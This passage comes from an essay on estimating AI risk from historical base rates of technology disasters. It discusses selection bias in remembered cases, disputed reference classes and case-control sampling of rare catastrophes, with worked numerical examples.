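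Finally, the researcher should publish every case that dropped out, with the reason. Suppose 40 of the 200 technologies have no usable records, and eight of the other 160 were disasters. The disaster rate is 5% among those 160, but for the whole sample it could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the missing 40 was a disaster, to 24%, if all of them were. AI Impacts published a list of the suggestions it left out, and Hansen and Tickner published all 88 of their alleged false alarms, so critics can at least check what is missing.

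### Working backwards from what people remember

Drawing and coding a sample takes months, and people argue about AI every day. When all they have is a set of remembered cases, they can run the selection formula in reverse. The formula multiplies the true odds of disaster by *a*/*b*, which is how much more readily people remember a disaster than a quiet case. Dividing the remembered odds by the same ratio recovers the true odds. If *m* is the share of disasters among remembered cases and *r* is *a*/*b*, the true share is

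*p* = *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*).

In the original example, 80 of the 175 remembered technologies (about 46%) were disasters. Estimating the true rate requires knowing how rarely people recall the technologies that weren't.

| How often people recall a quiet case, compared with a disaster | True share of disasters |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 46% |
| One-quarter as often | 17% |
| One-eighth as often | 10% |
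| One-sixteenth as often | 5% |
| One-thirty-second as often | 2.6% |

At the bottom of the table, doubling the ratio roughly halves the estimated base rate, so a factor-of-two uncertainty in the ratio produces about the same uncertainty in the base rate. The calculation still shows what a belief about the base rate implies. If 46% of the cases someone remembers are disasters, and they think the true rate is above 20%, they must also think that people remember disasters less than 3.4 times as readily as quiet cases. That seems doubtful, because few people have heard of any quiet technology's safety record.

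Researchers could estimate the ratio by drawing technologies from a frame, sorting them by outcome and asking people which ones they had heard of. But the sorted sample would also give them the base rate, so they wouldn't need the inversion. The inversion is most useful when somebody has measured the ratio in one field, such as chemicals, and has reason to think memory works similarly in another.

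It fails completely for a collection that includes only one kind of case, such as a website of groundless alarms, because every entry is of that kind no matter how common such cases really are.

### Biased lists and disputed reference classes

Sampling frames have their own biases. Patents leave out secret weapons, techniques that companies keep to themselves and ideas that people dropped before filing. An old encyclopedia leaves out topics its editors found uninteresting. Drawing cases by rule doesn't fill these gaps, but readers can see what the frame contains, and researchers can compare the results with those from a second frame that has different gaps. If patents and an encyclopedia give similar rates, the bias of either one is less likely to explain the result.

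People also disagree about which frame is relevant. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about AI systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" although both transformed society, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

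In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places warnings about AI among failed predictions of doom. He cites H. G. Wells, who thought the end of "everything we call life" was close, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. These examples are selected in the same way as those in an archive of groundless alarms. Mueller also cites a British prime minister's prediction that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the war killed tens of millions of people, so the warning was not simply a false alarm.

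The historian Adam Tooze suspects that people choose historical comparisons for their endings. Fascism lost and governments managed the nuclear arms race, so these stories are implicitly reassuring. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) asks whether people would use such stories so casually if they had nightmarish endings. He may well be right about the grand political histories he discusses, but his suspicion applies less to the *Hindenburg* and Chernobyl, which people cite because they ended badly. Counting the analogies in a random sample of articles about AI would show whether reassuring or disastrous endings are more common.

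The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that different ways of using reference classes gave starting probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. With a range that wide, people could pick a class that supports what they already believe.

One response is to take a weighted average of the rates from several classes. Equal weights on the lowest and highest of these figures give (1/10,000 + 1/6) / 2, or about 8%. A weight of only 10% on the highest figure still gives 1.7%, nearly all of it from that figure. Refining the low estimate hardly changes the result, so people who disagree about the average should concentrate on whether the class with the highest rate deserves any weight. They should also settle the weights before they see the rates, for the same reason that coders should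 record features before outcomes.

### Whether AI is a typical technology

A random sample of technologies will mostly contain technologies nothing like AI. The slowest domains in the patent study include candles, hammocks and clothes hangers. A critic can reasonably ask why their history should affect anyone's expectations of AI.

In the patent study, only 201 of the 1,757 domains (11%) improved faster than integrated circuits, which improved by 36.5% a year. The share was 61% in computers and communications (106 of 174 domains) and about 6% elsewhere. Because the share differs so much by field, a researcher studying AI should draw more cases from computing, as long as the rule for doing so does not depend on the outcome. Narrowing the sample to closer comparisons leaves fewer cases, though, and each further restriction gives the researcher another chance to exclude inconvenient ones.

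Sempere estimated that about 10% of technologies ever have a large, robust jump. He raised this base rate to 30% for AI, partly because GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, might have been such a jump. He admitted that he had no principled way of choosing the new number, but because he gave both, readers can see how much of the final estimate comes from history and how much from his view of AI.

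Direct measurements eventually make such adjustments unnecessary. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Even imperfect tests of AI models are far better evidence about AI's current pace than an average for all technologies. But a technology's rate of improvement does not show how often such technologies cause great harm. There is much less direct evidence on that question, so the base rate still deserves considerable weight.

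### Catastrophes too rare to sample

A small random sample will probably miss the cases that worry people most. If 1% of technologies cause a catastrophe, the chance that a sample of 50 contains none is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. A researcher would need to sample 299 technologies to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the required sample rises to about 3,000, which is more than the number of domains in the patent study.

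Because famous disasters are easy to find, a better design includes every disaster in the sampling frame and compares them with a random sample of the cases without one. Epidemiologists use a similar method, the case-control study, for rare diseases. Selecting disasters because they were disasters is harmless here, because the other cases provide the missing comparison and the researcher knows what fraction of them was sampled.

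Suppose a frame contains 2,000 technologies, of which 20 caused disasters and 1,980 were quiet, meaning they caused none. A researcher studies all 20 disaster cases and a random sample of 198 quiet ones. Of the technologies studied, 15 that caused disasters and 60 quiet ones spread within ten years. Each sampled quiet technology represents ten, which gives these estimates for the whole frame.

| | Disasters | Quiet cases | Share with a disaster |
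|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within ten years | 15 | 600 | 2.4% |
| Spread more slowly | 5 | 1,380 | 0.4% |

The fast-spreading technologies were about seven times as likely to cause a disaster. Finding the disasters takes some care, because a researcher who relied on fame alone would include Three Mile Island and might leave out Banqiao.

No sample of past technologies can include a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so the count will be zero whether the probability that AI causes one is one in a million or one in ten. A count of zero among 2,000 technologies is good evidence that a typical technology does not destroy the world. Whether AI is typical in this respect depends on how such a catastrophe would happen and what would stop it, which researchers have to investigate by studying AI.
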